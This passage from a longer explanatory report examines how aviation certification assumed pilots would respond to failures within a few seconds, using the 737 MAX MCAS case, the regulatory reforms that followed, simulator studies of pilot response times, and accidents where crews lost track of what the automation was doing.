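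The delay was a reasonable attempt to allow for ordinary pilots being slower. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to be using it as a design assumption, expecting an airline pilot to respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. A test pilot already knows which correction to make and only has to wait out the four seconds, while an airline pilot has to use them to notice the problem, work out what it is and choose a response.

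The guidance also required little evidence that four seconds was long enough. It noted that recognition time could vary with the type of failure, but manufacturers had to justify their figure only if it was less than one second. They could assume one second even for a confusing failure, without showing that pilots could recognise it that quickly.

A separate three-second figure appears in the regulation 14 CFR 25.255, which requires manufacturers to show that an airliner remains controllable after its trim has moved in the wrong direction for three seconds. The three seconds represent how long the trim might run before the pilot reacts. European rules use the same figure.

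To show that the 737 MAX complied, Boeing used three seconds of stabiliser movement at the normal flaps-up electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, a total of 0.6 degrees. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, which would have given 0.81 degrees in the same time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that Boeing had not used the higher rate, even though a failure could move the stabiliser that fast. It also questioned whether three seconds was suitable for automatic trim, because a pilot has to recognise that the system has failed before stopping it.

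### The MCAS calculation

Boeing's reasoning about unwanted MCAS trim was simple. If a pilot took one second to recognise it and three to react, the stabiliser would move

0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees

Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily overcome a movement of that size. On the accident flights, however, the first activation lasted much longer.

| Case | Trim rate (degrees per second) | Duration | Movement |
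|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's out-of-trim test | 0.20 | 3 s | 0.6 degrees |
| Assumed pilot response | 0.27 | 4 s | 1.08 degrees |
| Ethiopian 302, first activation | 0.27 | 9 s | about 2.4 degrees |
| Lion Air 610, first activation | 0.27 | 10 s | about 2.7 degrees |

These movements are calculated, but the Ethiopian flight recorder showed the stabiliser moving 2.5 units (about 2.5 degrees), close to the calculated figure and more than four times the movement in the out-of-trim test.

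The first MCAS activation also lasted 10 seconds on the earlier Lion Air flight, which landed safely. None of the three crews stopped the first activation within four seconds. The Ethiopian captain began trimming against MCAS a few seconds after its first activation ended.

The four-second calculation also covers only one activation, but MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming. If a pilot interrupts every activation after four seconds but reverses only half of the movement, each round leaves the stabiliser another 0.54 degrees nose-down. After four rounds it has moved 2.16 degrees, nearly as far as in one full activation, even though the pilot responded within the assumed time in every round.

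Delay also leaves the stabiliser further out of position, which makes the trim wheel harder to turn by hand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that the FAA check whether Boeing's four-second assumption was cautious enough for a runaway stabiliser.

### What the 2019 reviews found

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the recognition and reaction times the FAA assumes, but it did find research on private and airline pilots that measured much longer times, in some cases many minutes. The review lasted only about five months and could have missed a supporting study, though FAA staff were on the team and would have had a good chance of finding one.

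The reviewers traced the three-second reaction time back to an era when crews constantly monitored the autopilot, citing an FAA circular of July 1968. Autopilots have since become more reliable and cockpit alerts have improved, so the reviewers doubted that pilots still watched the autopilot as closely. The three-second figure may therefore have become less realistic as the equipment improved, because, as Bainbridge argued, a person who rarely needs to intervene is less ready to do so.

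MCAS differs slightly because it operated only with the autopilot off. The pilots already had their hands on the controls, which should have helped them respond quickly. But they had to deal with false alerts that Boeing had left out of its simulator tests.

Boeing told the NTSB that those tests examined how pilots responded to unwanted MCAS trim, regardless of the cause. But the cause matters to pilots because it determines which other alerts appear. FAA rules already required manufacturers to consider warning cues, the corrective action needed and the crew's ability to detect faults.

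Boeing also did not identify MCAS as a system that had to comply with 14 CFR 25.1302, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. That regulation requires manufacturers to show that cockpit equipment, "individually and in combination with other such systems", allows trained crews to do their tasks safely. Assessing MCAS under that rule might have revealed the problem of several alerts at once.

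One review found that the four-second figure had no known scientific basis, and the other found that Boeing's tests of pilots' responses left out much of what would happen in a real failure. Better research on response times would not have fixed the tests, because times measured without the false alerts of a real failure could still have been too short.

The international reviewers wanted the FAA to base recognition and reaction times on scientific studies that accounted for surprise and normal operating conditions. Manufacturers would have to justify the times they used for each failure, and test pilots would have to wait that long before correcting the failure.

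The first five of the NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA concern pilot response. The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reconsider its MAX safety assessments, taking account of every alert that might accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary (A-19-10). It asked the FAA to require the same for all other airliners certified in the United States (A-19-11) and to notify foreign regulators (A-19-12). It also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots (A-19-13), write those methods into its rules and guidance, and re-examine the existing assumptions (A-19-14).

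### The case for keeping a standard time

GAMA's working group of human factors specialists from aircraft and avionics manufacturers accepted much of the criticism of the old figures. It agreed that a response time suitable for a test pilot might not suit a pilot on an ordinary flight, and that a slow response could invalidate a hazard assessment.

But the group wanted to let manufacturers keep using standard times if they validated them. A manufacturer might start with four seconds, then test whether representative pilots could respond in that time in a realistic situation. The test would use the failure in question and include the effect of surprise. If the pilots were too slow, the manufacturer would revise the design or the safety assessment.

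There are good practical reasons for this. Response time depends on the malfunction, the circumstances, the action required and the individual pilot, so no regulator could publish a single number that would be correct for every failure. An airliner can also fail in far too many ways for a manufacturer to run a large study of each, and a pilot who has experienced a failure in a simulator can't be surprised by it in the same way again. GAMA suggested putting more effort into validation where the pilot's task was critical, the design was new or complex, or engineers were less confident in their assumptions.

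Even if all 30 pilots in a validation test respond in time, the true share of pilots who would be too slow could still be nearly 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A test of that size could expose a badly wrong assumption, such as Boeing's about MCAS, but it could not show that only 1 crew in 10,000 would be too slow, which is roughly what the earlier calculation required.

When a slow response could be catastrophic, even a validated response time is a weak reason to leave out a second sensor. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman who led the international review, wrote in its covering letter that manufacturers should remove or reduce hazards through design and minimise reliance on pilots as the main protection. Boeing's redesigned MCAS does this by comparing both vanes, so a single false reading no longer triggers an activation that pilots must counter in time.

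The international reviewers wanted the FAA to establish appropriate times, whereas the GAMA group proposed that industry develop the method for demonstrating them, which the FAA could then cite in an advisory circular. Manufacturers know their aircraft best, but they also save money when a failure is graded less severe, so the FAA would need enough expertise of its own to reject a weak method.

### The 2020 act and its missing start date

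In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 119 bars the FAA from certifying a new or modified airliner with 30 or more passenger seats unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. The manufacturer must base these assumptions on test data, analysis or another form of technical validation, and take account of the scientific consensus on response times.

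However, the ban begins only on the day after the FAA issues regulations following an expert safety review. The FAA had to start the review within 30 days of the act and report to Congress within 30 days of finishing it. The text of section 119 reproduced by GAMA gives no deadline for completing the review or issuing the regulations. It also requires only regulations that the FAA considers necessary to carry out the review's recommendations, so the ban might never begin if the FAA decided that none were necessary.

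As of late 2026, there is no clear public sign of the review's report or the regulations. The FAA may have done some of the work without much publicity, but the ban does not appear to have taken effect.

Section 115 of the act has had a more visible result. It required the FAA to write regulations under which manufacturers modifying an existing airliner would have to assess every significant design change, using realistic pilot response times, and give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions. In August 2024 the FAA replaced its 1988 circular with *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which emphasises clear documentation of failures and pilots' response times, as section 115 instructed. This should make it easier for FAA staff to spot an unrealistic assumption. But manufacturers don't have to follow the circular, and a response time they document could still be unrealistic.

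The FAA changed the underlying regulations at the same time. Its rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024, mainly deals with hidden failures that could become catastrophic in combination with another failure. It also makes safety assessments more consistent between aircraft systems. None of the main changes the FAA lists in the rule concerns how quickly pilots respond.

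An advisory committee's working group had recommended some of this reform in the early 2000s. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the recommended changes to the assessment rules in 2003, but the international reviewers complained in 2019 that the FAA's delay still let manufacturers use "geriatric guidance".

According to GAMA, in 2022 EASA proposed changes to its rules on cockpit equipment and issued a memorandum on human factors in hazard assessments, which included a point on flight crew response.

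### New methods and old numbers

GAMA has since published two of the methods that its working group called for. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) sets out a process in which engineers state their assumptions, break the crew's work into tasks, identify errors the crew might make and judge how serious each would be. In December 2025, GAMA published a guide to choosing representative pilots for human factors tests. In the 2020 act, Congress had told the FAA to ensure that manufacturers' evaluations included airline pilots with different levels of experience.

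Both methods could help a manufacturer check whether its assumptions are realistic. But the group's second recommendation in 2023, a separate method for demonstrating response times, is not in GAMA's list of publications.

The NTSB's recommendations have had mixed results. In slides on its human factors work, the FAA (2021) promised to address all the recommendations from expert reviews of the MAX. Boeing's redesign and the new pilot training partly meet recommendation A-19-10. However, the FAA's 2024 rule lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, from 1999, 2002 and 2014, and none from 2019. The 2014 recommendation overlaps with the 2019 ones because it calls for manufacturers to identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments when they use new technology. The FAA could also respond to the 2019 recommendations through guidance rather than regulation.

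A-19-14 was a recommendation that the FAA re-examine the assumptions in that guidance. In September 2025, the FAA's web page of current policy, *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, still listed both circulars that contain the one-second and three-second figures. The page was not fully up to date, since it also listed the 1988 circular, which the FAA had cancelled a year earlier. But it listed no newer edition of the other two, so the old response times were probably still in use.

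## How long do pilots take to respond to a failure?

In simulators, airline pilots take about four seconds to respond to a failure that sets off a clear warning and has a practised response. Many manufacturers have assumed a similar time. Pilots who first have to work out what has failed take between about 20 seconds and a minute on average. In one experiment, the slowest pilot took more than four minutes.

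### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic 747 simulator. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, the pilots faced three emergencies: a stall, an engine failure on take-off, and wind shear near the ground (a sudden change in wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift).

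In one study, all 18 pilots responded correctly to emergencies presented in the form they practise in training. When the same emergencies occurred in circumstances that training does not usually include, the pilots took longer to respond and frequently struggled or made critical errors, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society reported in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

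These pilots knew the procedures, so much of the difficulty was probably in recognising which one they needed. Geven, an airline pilot, said that routine drills give pilots no practice at recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take. In a drill, pilots know what is coming and roughly when, so they hardly have to detect, recognise or diagnose anything. A response time measured in a drill therefore covers little more than the action itself.

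### Autopilot failures in a light aircraft

In *Automation in General Aviation*, Beringer and Harris (1997) timed several parts of the response separately. At the FAA's aeromedical institute, 29 pilots flew a simulator of the Piper Malibu, a single-engine aircraft. A second study used 24 pilots, some of them from the first group. All were qualified to fly on instruments, and half of the second group held airline transport certificates, the licence an airline captain needs.

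The researchers told the pilots that the study was about using autopilots in routine flying. Each pilot then experienced four failures, about 15 minutes apart.

| Failure | Response timed | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot rolls the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees per second | Disconnecting the autopilot | 3.1 s | 42.8 s |
| Autopilot rolls the aircraft at 6 degrees per second | Disconnecting the autopilot | 8.5 s | 107.1 s |
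| Autopilot slowly lowers the nose | Disconnecting the autopilot | 15.4 s | 73.7 s |
| Trim runs nose-down | Cutting power to the trim | 16.1 s | 160 s |
| Trim runs nose-up | Cutting power to the trim | 23.5 s | 109.7 s |
| Attitude indicator fails | Identifying the failed instrument | 39.6 s | 264.6 s |

For every failure, the slowest pilot took more than four times as long as the median pilot.

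The fastest roll was the only failure for which the median time fell within four seconds. Nearly 80 percent of pilots disconnected the autopilot within five seconds. Even five seconds could be too late, since an aircraft rolling at 15 degrees per second reaches the 60-degree limit used in certification tests after four. Most pilots avoided reaching the limit by turning the control wheel against the roll before or while they disconnected the autopilot.

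Some of the longest times were partly a matter of choice. In the slower roll, 18 pilots disconnected the autopilot without trying anything else, after 5.9 seconds on average. Another 10 overpowered it by hand and took about 26 seconds to disconnect it. Several pilots said they liked to diagnose a failure while the autopilot was still on. The pilots who overpowered it had logged nearly twice as many recent hours of instruction and simulated instrument flying as those who disconnected at once, so lack of practice does not explain their slower times. They were already countering the roll, so their disconnection times overstate how long they took to act. But overpowering the autopilot is risky, because it may trim the other way.

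The attitude indicator shows whether the wings and nose are level. When it failed, it gradually came to show a right bank of 25 to 30 degrees. The autopilot relied on that reading and banked the aircraft to the left. Pilots levelled the wings after 22 seconds on average, but took 59 seconds to identify the failed instrument. A faint horizon visible between layers of cloud helped them regain control before they finished the diagnosis. Inside cloud, they would probably have had to first work out which instruments to trust.

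The nose-down trim failure was the most dangerous. Half the pilots took some action within about six seconds, and 90 percent did so within 15. But 13 of the 24 pilots lost the aircraft, meaning that the researchers stopped the simulation because the aircraft was descending fast within 100 feet of the ground or had exceeded its speed limit. Most pilots began by pressing the autopilot disconnect switch, which interrupted the trim only while they held it down. To stop the trim for good, they had to pull a circuit breaker. In one typical loss, the nose was 18 degrees below the horizon less than seven seconds after the failure began.

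An alarm made no detectable difference, although the groups were too small to rule out a benefit. Of the 13 pilots who lost the aircraft, seven had an alarm and six did not. In the first study, two pilots never heard the tone, possibly because they had lost some high-frequency hearing. The researchers had also made this failure harder than it would be in the real aircraft, where the autopilot disconnects by itself when the trim runs away. In the simulator, the autopilot stayed on and at first compensated for the trim, which hid the problem.

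Beringer and Harris also report that FAA staff had suggested the delays used in certification tests came from a 1960s study of airline pilots' responses at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study supporting the delays. If the FAA staff are right, the delays were based on some evidence, but it came from pilots of a much earlier generation.

### Test pilots and airline pilots

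Test pilots fly many of the trials that certification depends on, so it matters whether airline pilots respond as quickly. *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared eight test pilots with eight airline pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. All 16 had been A320 captains.

| Event | Response that stopped the clock | Test pilots (average) | Airline pilots (average) |
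|---|---|---|---|
| Wind shear, with a flashing and a spoken warning | Pushing the thrust levers fully forward | 4.0 s | 4.1 s |
| Jammed stabiliser, with a message naming the fault | Pressing the trim switch | 5.5 s | 4.9 s |
| Blocked airspeed sensors, which pilots had to recognise for themselves | Levelling the aircraft | 23.4 s | 42.6 s |

The small differences in the first two events could easily be due to chance. In the third, airline pilots took 19 seconds longer than test pilots, a large gap even for groups of this size. The pilot had to notice that the displayed speed did not match what the aircraft was doing, without a warning that identified the problem.

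Levelling an aircraft takes longer than pressing a switch, so the third response time includes more than recognition and diagnosis. The test pilots also had about 3,400 more flying hours on average, which makes it hard to separate the effect of test flying from that of general experience. All of the pilots knew the session would include unexpected events, so they had more reason to suspect the airspeed than an airline pilot would on an ordinary flight.

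These results suggest that a test pilot can stand in for an airline pilot when the failure is obvious and the response is simple. When pilots must identify the failure themselves, the usual allowance of a few extra seconds seems far too short.

### Why a wrong explanation persists

Startle is a brief bodily reaction to a sudden stimulus, such as a loud bang. Surprise is the mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. A slow autopilot failure can surprise a pilot without startling them.

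Landman and colleagues (2017) developed a model of how startle and surprise affect pilots. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) include it in their review for the FAA, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*. In this model, pilots understand a situation through a "frame", a set of ideas about what is happening and what should happen next. The frame guides where they look, how they interpret what they see and what they do. They can often fit a small discrepancy into their frame. When the mismatch becomes too large, they are surprised and have to find another frame that fits.

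A pilot's wrong explanation of a problem can last because it also guides where the pilot looks for evidence. A pilot who believes the autopilot is causing a problem will look at the autopilot and may never check the trim. Beringer and Harris describe a possible case. The pilot of a light aircraft told air traffic control that he could not turn off the autopilot and was struggling to control the aircraft. He flew for another 45 minutes before crashing on the approach to Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Investigators found the trim fully nose-down, which meant he needed about 45 pounds of force to hold level flight. Beringer and Harris thought the autopilot was probably already off and that the pilot had not detected the trim problem, or had not diagnosed or disabled its cause.

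Even 45 minutes did not save him, but a wrong frame is harder to replace in only a few. Finding a new frame takes deliberate reasoning, which stress impairs. Stress also draws attention to alarms and other conspicuous signals, and away from a systematic search. Meanwhile, the pilot has to fly the aircraft. If the search for a new explanation is slow, time runs short and stress increases. A pilot in a hurry may also settle on a new explanation that is just as wrong.

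The first minutes of Lion Air 610 fit this description quite well. According to *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), the captain called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, but the first officer had difficulty finding the checklist and could not remember its memory items. Unreliable airspeed could reasonably explain the conflicting speed readings, but not why the nose kept dropping. While the crew worked on the checklist, they also had to keep countering MCAS.

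A strong startle can make matters worse at first, impairing a pilot's thinking for up to 30 seconds, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The initial reflex is much shorter, but *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots* describes how a startle combined with a threat can set off or intensify a stress response, particularly if the threat persists, as it usually does in an aircraft emergency.

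Landman and colleagues also tested surprise in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Twenty airline pilots recovered from a stall in a moving simulator, both when they expected it and when they did not. They had more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them.

### Four minutes or two hours

The crew of US Airways flight 1549 knew almost immediately what had gone wrong. In January 2009, their Airbus A320 hit several birds about 2,800 feet above the ground after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York, and both engines lost thrust. The captain landed the aircraft on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and everyone on board survived.

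The crew had no checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. They used the closest one, which was written for a failure at a much higher altitude, but did not have time to finish it. The captain started the auxiliary power unit (a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity) from memory, well before the checklist called for it. Chandra and colleagues thought this improved the outcome.

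In simulations for the NTSB's investigation, some pilots reached a runway if they turned back as soon as the engines failed. When investigators added 35 seconds for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, the aircraft could not get back. That delay was realistic because the real crew had to assess the engines and compare several places to land, and leaving it out would have made a return to LaGuardia look like a sound plan.

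The crew of Qantas flight 32 had far more time. In November 2010, one of their Airbus A380's four engines broke apart six minutes after take-off and cut electrical connections to other systems. The plane could still hold its altitude, so the crew circled near the airport and worked through the failure messages for 50 minutes. New messages appeared while the pilots were dealing with earlier ones. The crew landed an hour and 50 minutes after the engine failed, and nobody was hurt.

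The extra time let the crew question the instructions on their screens. They tried to understand and verify each message, and decided together not to transfer fuel as instructed, which was right because a fuel tank was damaged. They also tested how well the aircraft responded to its controls before attempting to land. The flight had extra pilots on board, including one assessing the captain and another assessing that assessor. Even with their help, the crew took most of an hour to work through the messages.

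A crew can sometimes handle a failure without finding its cause, as long as they understand the problem well enough to choose a safe action. In 2008, false angle-of-attack data sent Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, into two sudden descents from cruise. The captain never worked out why, but he noticed that the first officer's instruments and the standby instruments were still reliable, used them to fly by hand, and diverted. Many people on board were not wearing seat belts, and twelve people suffered serious injuries, but nobody died.

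### What simulators miss

Response times are probably shorter in simulators than in many real failures. Pilots in an experiment expect something to happen, and after the first of four failures in little more than an hour, they have good reason to expect another. They also know that they will survive. A pilot on an ordinary flight may not have seen a serious failure for years and has to consider that an odd reading might mean nothing.

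Response times measured in a simulator can also be too long. The Malibu simulator did not move, so a pilot who was looking elsewhere could not feel the aircraft start to roll. In a real aircraft, the pilot might have felt the roll and responded faster. Feeling the motion would help much less with a slow failure, which a pilot may not feel at all.

Researchers can make simulations less predictable. *Flight Simulation Scenarios for Commercial Pilot Training and Crew State Monitoring* (Comstock, Prinzel and colleagues, 2020) describes a NASA study in which 13 airline crews flew a complete flight from pushback to taxiing in. Problems affected later parts of the flight, as they would in reality. For example, a flap failure forced crews to land faster, which gave them less time to react to another aircraft crossing the runway. In the final questionnaire, 68 percent of the pilots rated the scenario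 as better than those they had flown at their airlines.

It also helps to check whether an event surprised the pilots. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* reports a newer experiment in which 26 professional pilots flew eight scenarios and completed separate questionnaires on startle and surprise. Their answers let researchers compare pilots by how surprised they were, instead of assuming that every unannounced event affected them equally.

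### Measuring responses on real flights

MITRE, which runs the FAA's research and development centre, has used flight recorders to avoid some of these problems. Its researchers started with data from 30 million flights over five years, according to McCollum in *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety*. They narrowed these to 16,000 records and studied stalls and cases where aircraft came too close to each other.

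The recorders store alerts, button presses and flight-control movements, so the team could time the whole recovery and each step in it, such as lowering the nose, adding power and levelling the wings. They also checked whether crews performed the steps in the right order and compared the time crews took with the time they had. From this they estimated how likely a crew was to run out of time, make a mistake or both.

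Timing the whole recovery is useful because a quick first response may still be inadequate. Chandra and colleagues cite a 1986 study of pilots' responses to warnings that they were about to hit the ground. Pilots reacted within about five seconds, but many then raised the nose too slowly and too little to have cleared the terrain.

MITRE's article gives none of the measured times, so it doesn't show whether four seconds is realistic. The two kinds of event it covers have established recovery procedures, which should make them easier to handle than a failure with no obvious explanation. A recorder shows when a pilot acted but not when the pilot understood the problem, so researchers would need other evidence, such as cockpit conversation or interviews, to divide a long delay into recognition, diagnosis and decision.

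### What the 2023 review could conclude

Chandra and colleagues did their review for the FAA at the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre. They found plenty of research on alerts, checklists and pilot errors, but very little on response times. The Malibu study, by then 26 years old, was one of the few they found that timed both when pilots detected a failure and when they acted to manage it. A year earlier, Hancock and colleagues had written that a formal meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies' results) was not possible for research on unexpected events.

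The Volpe researchers also examined 20 reports that airline and charter crews had submitted to a NASA safety database. Crews had trouble diagnosing the malfunction in about half of these cases. In nearly all of them, the crew could not fix the problem in flight, and most diverted or turned back. Crews often found it difficult to decide when to stop troubleshooting and start planning a landing. The reports did not include how long each step took, and pilots had written them from memory, so they cannot be used to fill in the missing response times.

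The FAA chose five accidents for the review: the two 737 MAX crashes, US Airways 1549, and Qantas flights 32 and 72. The three crews whose passengers all survived were more experienced than the two MAX crews. They were probably native English speakers, while the MAX crews may have been reading checklists and alerts in a second language. Both Qantas crews had a lighter workload when their problems began. The failures differed too, and five accidents are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

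Chandra and colleagues thought time pressure had probably worsened the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews' responses, but they could not tell whether either crew would have managed the failure with more time.

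## Why is it hard to tell what the automation is doing, and what displays help?

Extra time helps a crew only if they can use it to find out what has gone wrong. That can be difficult on an automated aircraft, because the automation may be in a different mode from the one the pilots expect, or it may correct for a fault so well that nothing looks wrong. A single fault can also set off so many alerts that the crew can't tell which one matters. Better displays would help with each of these problems, but some displays have misled pilots.

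### Losing track of the mode

When automated flight systems first entered airline cockpits, pilots wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. A system that shows these things clearly is called transparent.

Rosenkrans (2008) describes two forms of mode confusion. Pilots may believe the automation is in one mode when it is in another, or they may not understand how it behaves in its current mode. Either way, they may give it the wrong command or wait for a correction it will not make.

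Pilots lose track of modes partly because modes can change without a pilot selecting them. An autopilot in a climb, for example, switches modes by itself when it reaches the selected altitude. Other changes are side effects of something a pilot did for a different reason. After a change, the aircraft may fly much as before for a while, and the only sign may be a few letters on the flight mode annunciator, a strip at the top of the main flight display.

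Sarter and Woods (1993) collected their early research on the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its programmed route, in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. The collection includes a paper called "How in the world did we ever get into that mode?" In one of their experiments, airline pilots flew a simulated flight with events chosen to expose gaps in their knowledge of the system. The pilots could make it work in ordinary situations, but had gaps that could matter in an unusual situation with little time.

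A later study recorded where 20 airline pilots looked as they flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator (Mumaw, 2000). The results, published in 2007, showed that they looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was engaged, and often missed automatic changes. Sometimes they looked at the letters on the mode display but did not work out what the mode meant for the aircraft, so making the letters easier to see would solve only part of the problem.

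### Asiana 214

In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in good visibility but too high. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the pilot flying tried to descend faster by selecting a mode called "flight level change". The aircraft was below the altitude selected on the autopilot, so it began to climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This made the autothrottle change to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

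At 500 feet above the airport, the aircraft was flying at 137 knots, the correct speed for the approach, but its speed had been falling quickly and the engines were still at idle. It was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, instead of the roughly 700 needed to stay on the correct path. At about 200 feet, the pilots realized they were too low and too slow. They started to abandon the landing below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away in time. It hit a seawall, and three passengers died.

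The crew nearly restored automatic speed control by accident. Each pilot had a flight director, which displays bars showing how to steer. According to slides from the NTSB investigation, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling speed if both flight directors had been off at once. They never were, and the crew left the pilot flying's director off and the other on. It is hard to see how a pilot could have worked out that rule from the display.

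Besides the crew's mistakes, the NTSB listed the automation's complexity, and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it, as contributing factors. Asiana put more blame on the design. It argued that the aircraft gave inadequate warning when the autothrottle stopped maintaining speed, and that the separate low-speed alert came too late for a recovery (AIN, 2014).

Asiana was right about the low-speed alert, which came about 11 seconds before impact. Haworth, Feary and Mumaw, in *Response Timing*, a 2019 paper for a working group on cockpit systems, argue that an alert given too late has much the same effect as no alert. Designers of an alert have to allow for the time the crew needs to respond, the time the engines need to build up thrust, and the time the aircraft then needs to stop descending. One engine expert told them that large engines could take more than 30 seconds to build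 up thrust. They recommend basing the crew's allowance on slower pilots, at the 95th percentile, because roughly half of crews would miss a limit based on the average.

### Faults that the automation hides

The China Airlines 747 with the failing engine is an example of masking, in which an autopilot corrects for a growing fault until it no longer can.

In a hypothetical case, an autopilot can turn the control wheel by up to 20 degrees, and a fuel leak on one side means it has to turn the wheel one more degree every minute to keep the aircraft level. The aircraft flies straight for 20 minutes. Then it starts to roll, and the pilot has to take over an aircraft that needs 20 degrees of control wheel to stay level. If an alert had sounded when the autopilot reached 10 degrees, the pilot would have had 10 minutes to look for the cause before the roll started.

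While writing his paper, Norman took part in an informal re-creation of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. In the original incident, the pilots had overlooked the turned control wheel. The second officer in the simulator also failed to notice it, even though he had read the incident report. Norman and his colleagues concluded that the wheel's position was not a conspicuous clue. This was only one informal trial, but it suggests that knowing about masking may not be enough to catch it.

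Norman also explained that designers tend to leave out this kind of feedback because the automation works without it. An engineer asked to build a device that keeps an aircraft level can do so without showing the crew how hard the device is working. The omission matters only when the device reaches its limit or fails.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed in the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. It had been cruising at 35,000 feet at night, and two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

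BEA's final report lists six groups of systems on the A330 that use speed data, including the flight controls, engine management and the ground proximity warning system. When the data became inconsistent, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The flight controls changed from "normal law", in which the computers prevent a stall, to "alternate law", in which that protection was lost.

The crew received messages about these consequences but not about their cause, even though the flight control computers had changed to alternate law because of a check designed to detect the blockage of several probes. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger.

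| Time after autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Pilot flying takes control and raises the nose |
| 4 s | Brief stall warning |
| 11 s | Pilot monitoring says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 13–20 s | Pilot monitoring reads out messages |
| 31 s | Left speed display is correct again, showing 223 knots, about 50 less than at the start |
| 42 s | Flight director bars reappear and call for a climb |
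| 46 s | Continuous stall warning begins; pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| About 1 min 5 s | Aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet |
| About 1 min 37 s | Captain returns; stall warning stops as the aircraft falls at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 min 23 s | Recording ends |

The crew quickly recognised the loss of speed data, within 11 seconds, but never connected it with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. In their simulator training, this failure had come without any messages, but now there were many, and they changed rapidly. While the pilot monitoring read them out, he was not watching the flight path, and the aircraft was soon climbing at 6,000 feet per minute. The warning for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. BEA thought the crew might not even have identified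 the stall warning among the other sounds.

The flight director probably made things worse, because its bars and the stall warning called for opposite actions. The bars had disappeared when the speed data failed, then came back automatically whenever enough data seemed valid, which made them look trustworthy. Shortly before the continuous stall warning, they were in a mode that directed a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and neither pilot called out the change of mode. BEA thought the pilot flying might have followed the bars, believing they would keep him at cruising altitude.

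Some of the usual signs of a stall were also missing. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot trying to hold altitude has to pull back more and more as the speed falls. The A330 in alternate law did not require this, and BEA thought that could have been one reason the pilot flying did not recognise the stall. Each pilot also had a sidestick rather than a large control column, so the pilot monitoring could not easily see that his colleague was raising the nose.

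A crew that did very little might have come through the first half-minute safely. In alternate law the A330 almost holds its level without nose-up or nose-down input, and the pilot mainly needed to keep the wings level with small movements. BEA studied other crews who had lost their speed data in cruise. None had used the emergency manoeuvre for that failure, and almost all who heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. The Air France crew were unusual in climbing, but their initial disbelief was fairly typical.

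### A stall warning that punished the right response

The continuous stall warning sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The warning depends on the angle of attack, and the A330's computers treated that measurement as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. That rule makes sense on the ground, where there is too little airflow to position the vanes that measure the angle. In flight, the wings were meeting the air at more than 40 degrees, which made the measured airspeed drop below 60 knots and silenced the warning.

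When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the angle of attack fell, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, which stopped the warning. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

By this stage the crew probably could not have saved the aircraft. BEA thought recovery would have required an extremely determined crew who understood the situation well, and every valid measurement of the angle of attack for the rest of the flight was 35 degrees or higher. The on-and-off warning also made diagnosis harder for the captain, who had been away when the problem began. But the interruptions cannot explain why the crew did not respond during the first 54 seconds, when the warning was continuous and correct.

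### Why Qantas 72 went better

Eight months earlier, the crew of another A330, Qantas flight 72, had handled false data successfully. One of the aircraft's three air data units began sending bursts of wrong values. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew got stall and overspeed warnings at the same time. New messages kept appearing, and old ones came back. When the flight control computers then pushed the nose down, the captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not respond.

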